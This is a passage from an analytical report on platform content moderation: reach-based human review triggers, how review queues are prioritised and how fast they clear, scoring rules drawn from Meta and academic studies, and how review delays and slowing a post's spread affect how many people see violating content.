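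When Snapchat launched Spotlight, its feed of short public videos, in November 2020, moderators screened each submission before it could appear, according to Tubefilter's *Snapchat Giving $1 Million Per Day To “Top” Creators* (2020). By August 2023, according to Snapchat's owner, Snap (2023), AI reviewed every video before it got any distribution, and human moderators reviewed a video after it had gained more viewers but before it could reach a large audience. This process combines a view-count trigger with control over a prominent feed. Snap does not say how many views trigger human review, or whether distribution pauses while the video waits.

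Like TikTok, Snap applies a stricter standard to recommended content than to other posts. Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility* explains that some content may stay on Snapchat but go only to friends, subscribers or other narrower audiences.

TikTok's rule for popular videos is less definite, since TikTok says only that its systems "may" send them to moderators. The company says the rule is meant to limit the spread of violations and keep the recommendation feed suitable for a general audience. The only view threshold comes from Andrew Kaung, who worked on user safety at TikTok from December 2020 to June 2022. He told the BBC for *'It stains your brain'* that videos neither the automated tools nor users had flagged went to a person only after reaching a certain number of views, at one point 10,000. Kaung feared that this exposed younger users to harmful videos before anyone reviewed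 them. The figure is at least four years old, and TikTok may well have changed it.

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, adds checks as a video's audience grows. It described them on a website that its president, Han Shangyou, announced in March 2025 (TechNode, *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues*, 2025). The Chinese site Ganhuoku (2025) summarises the process as three successive reviews that combine machine and human checks. Douyin assesses all content, and it assesses content with more traffic more often and against stricter standards.

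Repeated checks give reviewers another chance to catch what an earlier check missed. A system can also raise the standard at each stage, so that a video acceptable for a small audience becomes unacceptable for a large one. That makes sense if a larger audience means more harm, but creators may struggle to understand why a video that passed yesterday fails today.

Douyin's account also helps explain why popularity can't replace a safety check. One of its recommendation models turns users and videos into sets of numbers and looks for close matches, which, as TechNode notes, doesn't require understanding what a video contains. The model predicts actions such as likes and shares, so a dangerous video that people enjoy sharing can score very well.

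These disclosures cover posts in general. The companies don't report separate view triggers for AI-made content, so the same ones presumably apply to it.

### Wikipedia, China and the European Union

The English edition of Wikipedia uses a prominence trigger for search engines. Anyone with the link can read a new article at once, but Wikipedia tells search engines not to list it until a volunteer has reviewed it or 90 days have passed. Until then, other editors can improve the article, while most of the readers who would find it through a search have to wait. The time limit keeps a backlog from hiding good articles indefinitely, but it also allows a bad article to become searchable without review.

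China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also connect human involvement to prominent placement. They require companies to set up ways for people to intervene in recommendations. Companies must also actively present content that reflects "mainstream values" in key places, including home pages, lists of popular searches and rankings. Unlike the platforms' own triggers, the rules set no audience size at which a person must check an item, and they cover promoting approved content as well as keeping harmful content out. They are evidence that a government can regulate prominent positions separately from the rest of a service, but not that doing so reduces harm.

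Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Gupta's *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (2026), and fines for breaking its transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

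This exemption ties review to reach less closely than a platform's trigger does. It applies when an organisation publishes a text for the public, however many people read it. A publisher can also label the text instead of reviewing it. For a news site that produces thousands of AI-written articles a day, labelling them all will usually be much cheaper than reviewing them, so the rule may lead to more labels without much more review.

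### Refusing to recommend AI-made videos

A platform can also limit the reach of AI-made content without asking a person to judge it. On 31 July 2026, Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) announced that wholly AI-generated videos were no longer eligible for recommendation on Spotlight. Videos that people edit or enhance with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible and carry a marker. Snap said it made the change because low-quality, repetitive AI content was spreading.

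Snap's ban on recommending AI-made videos differs from a review trigger because it depends on how a video was made rather than how far it has spread. It keeps even a harmless AI cartoon out of the feed but doesn't affect a dangerous video shot on a phone. The ban could still save reviewers a lot of work, because an AI-made video that is never recommended will rarely become popular enough to need a check. How much work it saves depends on how well Snap can recognise such videos, and Snap concedes that "no detection system is perfect."

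Gupta presents measures at LinkedIn, Snapchat, YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Google and Reddit as a single rule of "no human, no reach," but describes only Snapchat's as a ban on recommending AI-made videos. The other platforms have been less strict. YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its policy on mass-produced videos. This goes further than a recommendation ban for those channels, but other AI-made videos can still be recommended. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-made images and sound. LinkedIn lets users report posts that look like low-quality AI writing.

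*Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists similarly varied measures. Pinterest lets users see less AI content in their feeds, and X limits what creators can earn from AI-made deepfakes. Labels and earnings limits may discourage people from making or watching such content, but none of these measures sends a popular post to a human reviewer. On Snapchat, an AI-made video that the detector misses can still reach a moderator through the ordinary Spotlight process once enough people have watched it.

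## How the review queue is ordered

When a trigger fires, the post joins a queue for human review, along with posts that users have reported or classifiers have flagged. On a large platform the queue holds more posts than reviewers can check, so its order determines which posts they review and how long those posts wait.

According to Tech Brew's *Machine learning moves up the moderation stack* (2020), Facebook used AI mostly to flag and remove blatant violations until November 2020, when it also began using AI to sort the posts waiting for its roughly 15,000 moderators. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) is the best public description of how these queues work. Written by Facebook employees, it describes the simulator the company used to test changes, such as hiring more reviewers, before making them.

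### Jobs, reviewers and queues

A *job* is a request to review one piece of content. Each user report or classifier flag creates a job, so if two users report the same post at different times, the system creates two jobs. Makhijani and colleagues also simulated a program that regularly checks posts' type, views so far and classifier score, and creates a job for each post that meets set criteria. That program works as a reach trigger.

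Each queue holds similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one country. A reviewer's skills, such as knowing a language, determine which queues they can work on. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a group of queues, then a queue within it, then the job with the highest priority. The reviewer can approve the content, act against it or pass the job to someone else. *Turnaround time* is the time from when a job enters the queue to the decision, so it is the same as the review delay for jobs created by a reach trigger.

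The priority of a job comes from a formula, and the system can reorder the queue as new information arrives. One formula in *QUEST* is meant for checking most of the content that gets a very large audience:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃).

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are classifiers' estimates of the probability that a post is about civic matters, health or Covid, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that the company chooses. Suppose all three weights are 4, and a post with 50,000 predicted views is 90% likely to be about Covid. Its priority is 50,000 × 4 × 0.9 = 180,000, which puts it ahead of a football clip with 150,000 predicted views. A post that is only 20% likely to be about Covid gets no boost, because 4 × 0.2 is less than 1.

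This formula does not estimate whether a post breaks the rules, so reviewers will see many popular posts that are fine, but also popular violations that every classifier missed. With larger weights, reviewers check more of the posts on the chosen topics and fewer popular posts overall. In the simulations, a weight of 4 gave at least half of the possible gain on the chosen topics, with a modest loss elsewhere. The published curves use simulated data and disguised scales, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not its size on Facebook.

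The company also has to rank the queues against each other. If reviewers always take jobs from the most important queue first, they may never get to the others. Makhijani and colleagues compared this strict order with a split that reserved 40% of job requests for a less important group of queues. The strict order achieved more when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better once there were enough, partly because it also brought forward some valuable jobs that the strict order had put last.

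### Why a nearly full queue slows down

*QUEST* describes a plan to move a queue to a review centre in Texas. Reviewers had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of jobs, so they were busy 96.4% of the time. The move would have raised the work to 1,653 hours and the busy time to 99.6%. In the simulation, this 3% increase in work made average turnaround about seven times as long, rising from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes).

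This happens because jobs arrive unevenly. When many come at once, some have to wait, and reviewers can only catch up in time that new jobs don't need. They can't save idle time from a quiet spell for later. Before the move, reviewers had 59 spare hours, so if a burst of reports left five hours of work waiting, they could clear it in about a twelfth of the period. Afterwards they would have had seven spare hours, so the same backlog would take about 70% of the period, and another burst would probably arrive before they finished.

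In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times,

average turnaround = s / (1 − ρ),

where s is the average time a review takes and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. Cutting the spare time from 59 hours to seven makes turnaround 8.4 times as long in this model, fairly close to the simulation's 7.1.

As ρ approaches 1, the formula gives longer and longer waits, and above 1 the backlog keeps growing. Gocmen and colleagues describe content moderation as overloaded in this sense. Reviewers never reach most of the posts at the bottom of an overloaded queue, and those posts leave it only when people stop viewing them.

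The arithmetic doesn't depend on who or what made the posts, so if AI-made posts added 3% to the work of a queue this busy, waits would probably lengthen in much the same way. A reach trigger limits how many of those posts enter the queue, but the platform still has to leave reviewers some spare time if it wants quick decisions.

### Three ways to score a post

Gocmen and colleagues list three scoring rules that platforms use. The *probability rule*, which LinkedIn has used, ranks posts by their probability of violating policy. The *speed rule*, used at Meta, multiplies that probability by the post's views in the latest period. The *remaining-views rule*, which Meta's researchers considered in their work with QUEST, multiplies it by a forecast of the post's future views.

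The three rules can each choose a different post from the same queue, as in this invented example:

| Post | Probability of violation | Views in the last hour | Predicted remaining views | Speed score | Remaining-views score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a small group | 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Breaking-news clip | 30% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Health video | 20% | 400 | 50,000 | 80 | 10,000 |

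The probability rule puts the insult first, the speed rule puts the news clip first and the remaining-views rule puts the health video first. If the scores are right, reviewing the insult prevents an expected 900 violating views and reviewing the health video prevents 10,000. The news clip has only 6,000 views left, but most of them will probably arrive within the next hour or two, while reviewing the health video that much later would prevent nearly as many violating views as reviewing it now. A reviewer who has time for both should start with the news clip.

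The probability rule looks poor by this measure because it ignores audience. It also uses reviewers' time on the posts that software could most safely decide alone. LinkedIn lets software decide some of them. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that its system automatically decides about 10% of queued content, with better precision than a typical human reviewer, and leaves reviewers to concentrate on severe and ambiguous cases.

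### Severe posts with small audiences

To give severe posts with few views a chance of review, Meta uses a measure called *integrity value*, which Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, define as

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Severity is a number that depends on the type of violation, and it is zero for a post that breaks no rule. Suppose a mild violation has a severity of 1 and will get 20,000 more views, while a threat of violence has a severity of 50 and will get 30. Multiplying severity by views gives the mild post a score of 20,000 and the threat 1,500. Adding a constant of 1,000 to each view count before multiplying raises the scores to 21,000 and 51,500, so the threat goes first.

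The constant works like a fixed number of extra views for every post, so it matters far more for a post that will get 30 views than for one that will get a million. The larger the constant, the closer the ranking comes to severity alone. Setting it therefore means judging how much harm a post does regardless of its audience. Avadhanula and colleagues don't give the value that Meta chose.

When a reviewer becomes free, Meta's system ranks posts by how fast their integrity value is changing, rather than by the value alone. This favours posts that will get most of their views soon. If a post will get 20,000 views in the next three hours, each hour of waiting lets about 6,700 views happen before review, compared with about 140 for a post that will get 100,000 views over the next month.

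If the ranking literally uses the rate of change, the constant has no effect on it, because adding 1,000 to a quantity doesn't change how fast it rises or falls. Avadhanula and colleagues don't explain how severe posts with few views then keep a high place in the queue. The constant still counts in the total integrity value that Meta uses to compare ranking methods.

The system also has to estimate severity before anyone has looked at the post. Meta has many *risk models*, each for a particular type of violation, and their scores aren't directly comparable. The system rescales them according to how well each model's past scores matched reviewers' decisions, then uses the highest. It updates the rescaling every five minutes. After the European football championship final in 2021, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Staff quickly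 added a model to detect those emojis in discussions of football, and the system learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give it.

In August 2021 Meta compared this method with its previous one, which used a single model for all types of violation, on about 2.1 million jobs. With the same review capacity, the new method achieved 13% more integrity value. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so there was probably a gain, but its size is very uncertain. Meta estimated that the old method would have needed 780,000 more reviewer-hours a year to match the new one. Meta judged both methods by integrity value, so the test is evidence that the new one estimates severity better, but not that integrity value is a good measure of harm.

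Avadhanula and colleagues also report that in December 2021, about 15,000 reviewers checked some 2 million items a day, or about 133 each. On eight-hour shifts, that is around three and a half minutes per item, compared with 30 seconds in the earlier cost example. At Meta's pace, checking the top 1% of ten million daily outputs would take about 750 reviewers instead of 104.

### When waiting beats reviewing at once

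It may seem obvious that a reviewer should check a fast-growing post as soon as possible. Gocmen and colleagues constructed a small example in which this is a mistake. There are three kinds of posts, and their costs can be read as thousands of violating views:

| Post | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| BlueVideo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
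| RedVideo | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 27 |

One text post and one video arrive in each period, and there is time to review one post. Half of the videos are blue and half are red, but nobody can tell a video's color until the second period.

The speed rule puts a new video first, because it gets 3,000 views in the current period and a Text gets 2,000. The remaining-views rule does the same, because a new video has an equal chance of getting 3,000 or 27,000 views, an average of 15,000, compared with 10,000 for a Text. Under either rule, the reviewer checks every video on arrival and never gets to a Text. Each Text then collects all of its 10,000 violating views, so the platform's total is 10,000 per period.

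Now suppose the reviewer leaves every new video alone for one period. This adds 3,000 views per period to the total. In half of the periods, the video from the period before turns out to be red, and the reviewer removes it. In the other half it is blue and needs no review, so the reviewer can check the new Text. Half of the Texts therefore go unreviewed, which adds an average of 5,000 views per period. The total is 8,000, a fifth less than before.

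Waiting one period before checking a video is better here because reviewers are scarce, new videos get few views in their first period, and those views are a good guide to how many will follow. If new videos got more than 5,000 views in their first period, checking them immediately would be better.

### Putting a price on a review

To turn this idea into a general rule, Gocmen and colleagues treat each post as a version of the *ski-rental problem*. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent skis each day or buy a pair once, and buying is cheaper only if they ski for long enough. Leaving a post up is like renting, because violating views add up with each period. Reviewing it is like buying, because it takes reviewer time once, and that time could have been spent on another post.

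Call the price of a review γ, measured in violating views. Let i be the current state of a post, such as its age and its views so far, and let c(i) be the violating views it will get this period if nobody reviews it. The lowest expected cost from now on is

V(γ, i) = min{γ, c(i) + Vᶠ(γ, i)},

where Vᶠ(γ, i) is the average of that lowest cost over the states the post might be in next period. The platform can work this out backwards. In a post's last period there is no future cost, so V is the smaller of γ and that period's views. Knowing this, it can calculate V for the period before, and so on back to the start.

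A post's score, or index, is the cost of not reviewing it now:

index = c(i) + Vᶠ(γ, i).

The reviewer takes the post with the highest index. Past records of how many posts arrive and how many reviewers are available determine γ, which is higher when reviewers are scarcer. In the example, γ is 10 because one more review would go to a Text and prevent 10,000 views.

A new video's index starts with 3 for this period. Next period, the video is equally likely to be blue, which adds no further cost, or red. Leaving a red video up would cost 24, but reviewing it would cost only 10, so the index is 3 + ½ × 10 = 8. The next table compares the three rules.

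| Post | Speed rule | Remaining-views rule | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video known to be red | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| New Text | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| New video | 3 | 15 | 8 |

Only the index puts a new text ahead of a new video. The remaining-views rule overrates the video because it counts the full 24 for a red video, as if this period were the last chance to review it. Gocmen and colleagues proved that as an overloaded system grows, the ratio of the average cost under their rule to the lowest cost achievable without knowing the future approaches one.

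Calculating the index exactly would be hard with billions of posts, so they also designed a simpler version:

score = probability of violation × (views in the last period + prediction of min{γ, remaining views}).

This is the speed rule when γ is zero, and it is close to the remaining-views rule when γ has no limit. The cap matters most for posts with a small chance of a huge audience. For example, a post with a 1% chance of 100 million more views and a 99% chance of none has 1 million expected remaining views, which would put it ahead of an equally suspicious post that is certain to get 500,000. With a cap of 10 million, its expected value falls to 100,000 and it goes behind the other post. If it does start to spread, its recent views will move it up the queue.

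Gocmen and colleagues tested the simpler version on the daily view counts of 14,041 real YouTube videos. The dataset didn't record violations, so they gave each video a random probability of violation between 0 and 100%. They varied the number of reviewers so that between 1% and 20% of the queued videos could be reviewed. Their rule led to at least 3.6% fewer violating views than the speed and remaining-views rules. It could also match those rules' results with 11 to 20% fewer reviewer-hours. The saving in hours is larger because, as in the earlier cost example, each extra hour of review prevents fewer violating views than the last.

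These numbers probably won't transfer exactly to a real platform. Because the violation probabilities were random, about half of the videos in the queue broke the rules, and rule-breaking was unrelated to popularity. The videos were also unusually popular. A video needed nearly 10 million views to be in the top 1%, about a hundred times as many as in the random sample of English-language YouTube described earlier. The improvement was smaller in a simulation of online advertising. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, since there was still an improvement when the team added errors to the violation probabilities.

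A version of the rule that used each video's actual future views did much better still, so more accurate forecasts would help. Any conclusion about AI-made posts is only an inference. If forecasts are less reliable for the new accounts that publish many of these posts, a platform would learn more from a short wait, but it would have to test this on its own data.

### Deciding what joins the queue

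These scoring rules order posts already in the queue, but a platform must also decide which posts enter it. Platforms usually set two fixed thresholds on a classifier's score, then keep posts below the lower one, remove posts above the upper one and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds waste review capacity because the numbers of borderline posts and available reviewers change over time.

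They divide the harm into three losses. *Misclassification* is the loss from a classifier that has seen too few examples of a type of post and makes the wrong choice for the whole type. The loss from *unreviewed items* remains even when the classifier knows each type perfectly. If 30% of posts of one type break the rules and the classifier can't tell which ones, keeping them all leaves the 30% up, and removing them all takes down the 70% that are fine. The third loss, *congestion*, arises because every post that joins the queue makes others wait longer for someone to correct a wrong decision.

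Sending more posts to reviewers reduces the loss from unreviewed posts but adds to congestion. The proposed rule compares the two each time a post arrives. It multiplies the expected loss from leaving the post unreviewed by a fixed weight, and admits the post if the result is at least the number of similar posts already waiting. If the expected loss is 30 and the weight is one half, the post joins the queue as long as no more than 15 similar posts are waiting. A post therefore needs a higher expected loss to be admitted when the queue is longer.

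Lykouris and Weng show why sending reviewers no posts or every post fails, using an example in which one post arrives per period and reviewers can finish one every two periods on average. If the platform relies on AI alone, it wastes all of the reviewers' capacity. If it sends them every post, the queue grows until they are checking posts that nobody views any more. This second problem arises because reviewers take the oldest post first. If they took the newest first in this example, they would review about half of the posts while they were still fresh, which is as many as they have time for.

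The choice of posts also affects the classifier. Every decision a reviewer makes helps to train Meta's technology, for example, but reviewers only judge the posts they receive. Suppose that among posts containing a certain phrase, 10% of those with few views break the rules but only 1% of those with many views do. If reviewers see only the popular ones, the classifier will learn that the phrase is nearly harmless. It will then make mistakes on the less popular posts, which no person will check.

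A common remedy is to send reviewers some posts because the classifier is unsure about them. Meta's system does this by giving a higher score to posts that its risk models have little data on. Lykouris and Weng argue that this isn't always enough. In their example, texts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. Videos have short lives and arrive when the queue is already full of texts. Reviewing one video prevents little harm by itself, but a few reviews would teach the classifier to remove nearly all videos. A rule that considers each post in isolation ignores that benefit. Their solution is a priority queue for posts that the classifier most needs to learn about, which holds only one post at a time so that it doesn't use up the reviewers' hours.

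*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the same problem in language models that can pass questions to human experts with limited time. For review at amplification, this implies that a platform should reserve some reviews for posts with small audiences. These reviews directly prevent few views of violating posts, but they keep the machine screening accurate on outputs that never reach the trigger. This is an inference from the models, since neither Lykouris and Weng nor Meta measured the effect of reviewing only popular posts.

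### How Reddit's volunteers choose

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community and mostly decide for themselves what to review next. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 of these volunteers, who together moderated 408 communities. All but four used Reddit's moderation queue, which collects posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have held back.

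Of the 106 who did, 56 worked through at least part of the queue in order. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still going on. Others started with the oldest, often because it seemed fairer. One volunteer said the order was irrelevant as long as every report got a review, which makes sense where moderators can clear the queue. Another usually had fewer than 150 items and could get through them in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each for a queue of 150.

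The right order also depends on whether an item stays visible while it waits for review. A reported post usually does, so the harm it can do grows with its audience, and reviewing the newest or most-viewed posts first limits that harm. A filtered post stays hidden until a moderator releases it, so the delay hurts its author, who may have done nothing wrong. For this reason, several moderators checked filtered items first or started with the oldest. Others put users' reports ahead of anything a machine had flagged.

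Hardly any of this resembles ranking by predicted views. Some moderators came closest by checking posts before comments because more people see posts. Others checked comments first because they are more likely to contain personal attacks. One moderator compared the job to a firefighter's and looked for clusters of reports, which may mean that a whole discussion has gone wrong. A formula that scores each post separately would miss these clusters unless someone had designed it to account for them.

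When moderators choose items freely, two of them can pick the same one. About three-quarters of the moderators said they had worked on an item at the same time as a colleague, though most of them said it was rare. It happened more in large communities with large teams, where a backlog makes the wasted time matter most. Some moderators started from the middle or the far end of the queue to avoid this overlap.

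More than 84% of the moderators surveyed at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the rest of a conversation or the user's history. A priority score based on views and a classifier's estimate doesn't provide this information, and reviewers need time to find it. The survey relied on self-reports, and Bajpai and Chandrasekharan didn't measure whether any particular order reduced harm. The volunteers' methods are therefore evidence of what reviewers value, such as fairness to authors, but not evidence that a large platform could do without a ranking.

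## What happens while an output waits for review

Suppose a post reaches a trigger of 10,000 views while its views are doubling every hour. If a reviewer decides three hours later, the post has 80,000 views by then, and 70,000 of them arrived during the review delay. With a delay of 22 minutes, the average turnaround in Facebook's simulated Texas queue, it would have had only about 13,000. In general, a post's views grow during the delay by a factor of

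k = 2^(D/d),

where D is the review delay and d is the time the post takes to double. No post can keep doubling every hour for long. One that did would have more views than there are people in the world about 20 hours after the trigger.

### What a delay does to the preventable share

In the Pareto example with α = 1.2, checking the top 1% of outputs at the trigger could prevent about 39% of violating views if reviewers decided instantly. If each output's views double hourly until they reach their final total, they can grow eightfold during a three-hour delay. The delay then has the same effect as an instant decision at a trigger eight times as high, because outputs that stop growing before that point have no views left to prevent. Multiplying the trigger by k multiplies the preventable share by k^(1−α). For k = 8 this factor is 0.66, which cuts the share from 39% to about 26%.

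| Review delay | Views at the decision, if the post is still growing | Violating views preventable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 39% |
| 15 minutes | 12,000 | 37% |
| 1 hour | 20,000 | 34% |
| 3 hours | 80,000 | 26% |
| 6 hours | 640,000 | 17% |
| 12 hours | 41 million | 7% |

The preventable share falls much more slowly than the view count rises, because the biggest hits in this example go far beyond 80,000 views and get most of those views later. A delay does more damage where giant hits are rarer. With α = 1.5, the same three-hour delay reduces the preventable share from 14% to 5%.

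A platform could make up for slow review by lowering the trigger. To get decisions at 10,000 views despite a three-hour delay, it would have to send posts to review at 1,250 views. In the Pareto example, about 12 times as many posts reach 1,250 views as reach 10,000, and the extra work would make a busy queue even slower, so reducing the delay is usually better.

Slowing a post's spread also protects viewers, and it doesn't require hiring anyone. Because k depends only on the ratio of D to d, making a post take twice as long to double helps as much as reviewing it in half the time.

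### Removals on Facebook around the Capitol riot

Real posts don't double neatly and then stop, so measurements of actual removals are a useful check. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied the public Facebook pages of 2,551 American news publishers, some reliable and some known for misinformation. Another research team had recorded these pages daily through CrowdTangle, then Facebook's main transparency tool, which made it possible to spot posts that later vanished. Of about 2 million posts published between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021, 10,811 had disappeared. The data didn't show who had taken them down, but the pattern across publishers suggested that Facebook had removed the vast majority.

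To estimate how much engagement (reactions, shares and comments) a removal had prevented, Goldstein and colleagues looked at posts from the same page that had stayed up. They calculated how much engagement those posts typically received after the age at which the missing post was last seen, using separate growth curves for viral posts. They tested the method by pretending to remove 10,000 surviving posts, and the predicted total engagement was within 5% of the actual figure.

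Posts on these pages got 90% of their engagement in the first 30 hours. In the three weeks before 4 January 2021, the posts that disappeared had been up for a median of 21 hours when last seen, and their removal prevented about 21% of the engagement they would otherwise have received.

These numbers fit the exponential curve used earlier for the fast and slow posts. Reaching 90% of engagement after 30 hours implies a timescale of about 13 hours, so 20% remains after 21 hours. On the same curve, removing a post after three hours would prevent about 79% of its engagement.

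Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed in those three weeks were viral, which the study defined as having at least 14,600 engagements, but they had received 45% of the engagement. Around the time of a typical removal, a viral post was gaining 1,583 engagements an hour and an ordinary one 7.5. Removing one viral post an hour sooner would therefore have prevented about as much engagement as removing 200 ordinary posts an hour sooner.

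Facebook seems to have been slower to remove the viral posts, which had a median age of 24 hours when last seen. Part of this difference probably comes from defining viral posts by their engagement. A post that Facebook removes after two hours rarely has time to collect 14,600 engagements, so the viral group contains few quick removals. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Facebook neglected popular posts, though it shows that some very popular ones stayed up for a day.

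After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, Facebook's removals changed little at first. On 11 January the company announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who claimed that Donald Trump had won the election. Removals of individual posts then rose to 575 a day, from 183 in the earlier period. About half of these posts were more than 30 hours old. Removing the older posts prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement, because nearly everyone likely to engage with them had done so before the policy changed.

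The 21% figure has errors in both directions. The crawler checked each post only once a day, so a post may have stayed up for as much as 24 hours after its last sighting, in which case its removal prevented less engagement than estimated. But the crawler could also miss posts that Facebook removed within a few hours, and the data leaves out anything blocked before publication, so the study covers the slower part of Facebook's moderation. It also measures engagement instead of views, which CrowdTangle didn't report.

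### The time before anyone notices

Goldstein and colleagues measured how old posts were when they were removed, which is longer than the review delay because it includes the time before anyone flagged the post. European records suggest that the time before flagging can be much longer than the review delay.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected about half a million of these records for *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. The records were from 2024, and in them five platforms said they had acted because content was illegal. The researchers compared the dates of posting and removal, then fitted an exponential curve to estimate how long illegal content stayed up on average.

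| Platform | Records | Estimated average time from posting to removal |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The table is a poor guide to how careful each platform is. About 92% of the YouTube records concern copyright, and a copyright owner may not complain until long after a video goes up. For hate speech on YouTube, the estimate is 12 days. On TikTok, it ranges from one day for content that endangers children to 54 days for fraud. Platforms also base more than 99% of the decisions in the database on their own rules rather than the law, so these records cover a small and perhaps unusual selection.

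Platforms seem to act much faster once a post is reported. Truong and colleagues note that the companies' own transparency reports for 2024 give a median of less than 24 hours from notice to action, so most of the weeks and months in the table probably passed before anyone flagged the content. Adding reviewers can't shorten that period. A reach trigger can, because it sends popular posts to review even if no user or classifier has flagged them, but it doesn't help with illegal posts that have small audiences.

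Legal deadlines have the same limitation as extra reviewers. Before the Digital Services Act, Germany required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, but such deadlines apply only after a platform is notified. Strict deadlines can also lead platforms to remove lawful posts to avoid fines. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law because platforms would have had to decide what was illegal before a judge could.

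Truong and colleagues simulated how removal times affect the spread of illegal content. Their model had about 10,000 accounts, connected by follower links taken from Twitter. At each step, accounts posted new messages or reshared ones from their feeds, and every illegal message had the same chance of removal. The team varied that chance so that the average removal time ranged from two hours to about two years.

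When removal took less than nine hours on average, the spread of illegal content fell by roughly 95% or more. When it took one day on average, the number of people who saw illegal content and the number of times they saw it fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal had practically no effect on how much illegal content was in people's feeds.

The 60% looks inconsistent with the 21% on Facebook, where removal took a similar time. Part of the difference comes from how removal times vary around the average. Suppose a post's views arrive on an exponential curve with timescale T, and removal happens at a constant rate with an average time of τ. The share of views prevented is then

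T / (T + τ).

With T at 13 hours and τ at 24, removal prevents 35% of views. If the platform removed every post at exactly 24 hours, it would prevent only 16%. The average removal time is the same in both cases, but with a constant rate, some posts come down within the first few hours, before they get most of their views. A platform's average removal time is therefore a poor measure of how many views it prevents.

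Some of the remaining difference may come from the simulated network, where content spread only between followers. A feed that recommends posts to strangers can build an audience faster, so the nine-hour figure is not a safe target for posts that spread through recommendations.

### Leaving a post up, slowing it or pausing it

While a post waits for review, a platform can leave it alone, slow its spread or pause it. The next table applies these options to the post that doubles every hour, assuming review takes three hours. The last column reuses the Pareto example.

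| During the review | Views at the decision | Violating views preventable |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80,000 | 26% |
| Slowed, so that views double every three hours | 20,000 | 34% |
| Paused for two hours, then released | 20,000 | 34% |
| Paused until the decision | 10,000 | 39% |

Slowing the post's spread avoids most of the loss the delay would have caused, and people can still find and share the post. A pause with a time limit does equally well in this example, but it releases some bad posts before anyone has reviewed them, as Wikipedia's 90-day limit does.

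These figures apply only if the platform controls all of a post's growth. If it stops recommending a post but people keep sharing the link in private messages, the audience from those messages continues to grow. A pause on recommendations is therefore effective on TikTok, where the feed supplies much of the audience, but does little to slow material that spreads mainly through group chats.

### Slowing a story on Twitter

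Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated these options with data from the 2020 American election. They began with 430 misleading stories, such as false claims about the marker pens used on ballots, and found 544 bursts of Twitter activity about them. They based their simulations on the 454 bursts that their model fitted well, which covered about 10.5 million posts.

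The model moves forward in steps of five minutes. It tracks a quantity called virality, which measures how visible a story is:

expected posts in this step = exp(a + b × virality in the last step)

new virality = old virality × s × e^(−ct) + log(total followers of those who just posted).

Here a sets the background level of posting and b is how strongly people respond to what they see. The share of virality that carries over to the next step is s × e^(−ct), where t is the time since the burst began, so the share shrinks as the burst goes on. A post by someone with many followers makes the story more visible, which leads to more posts, until attention fades and the burst ends. The team estimated a, b, s and c separately for each burst, then ran the model with and without interventions.

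| Intervention | Reduction in total posts | 89% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the whole story after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9–94.4% |
| Removal of the whole story after four hours | 55.6% | 50.7–59.2% |
| Virality cut by 10% after four hours | 45.3% | 39.4–49.8% |

A circuit breaker that cut virality by 10% achieved about four-fifths of what complete removal did at the same point. The expected number of posts depends exponentially on virality, so a small change in virality can have a large effect. Suppose virality has raised posting from 1 to 150 posts every five minutes. Cutting virality by 10% lowers the expected number to 150^0.9, or about 91, a drop of 39%. Those 91 posts also reach fewer followers than 150 would have, which lowers virality again in the next step.

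A platform can reduce a post's virality only indirectly, by showing it to fewer people or no longer recommending it, and the study doesn't establish how much of either would produce the simulated 10% cut. The result supports the general idea that an early, partial slowdown can achieve much of what removal does, but it doesn't mean that showing posts to 10% fewer people will nearly halve misinformation.

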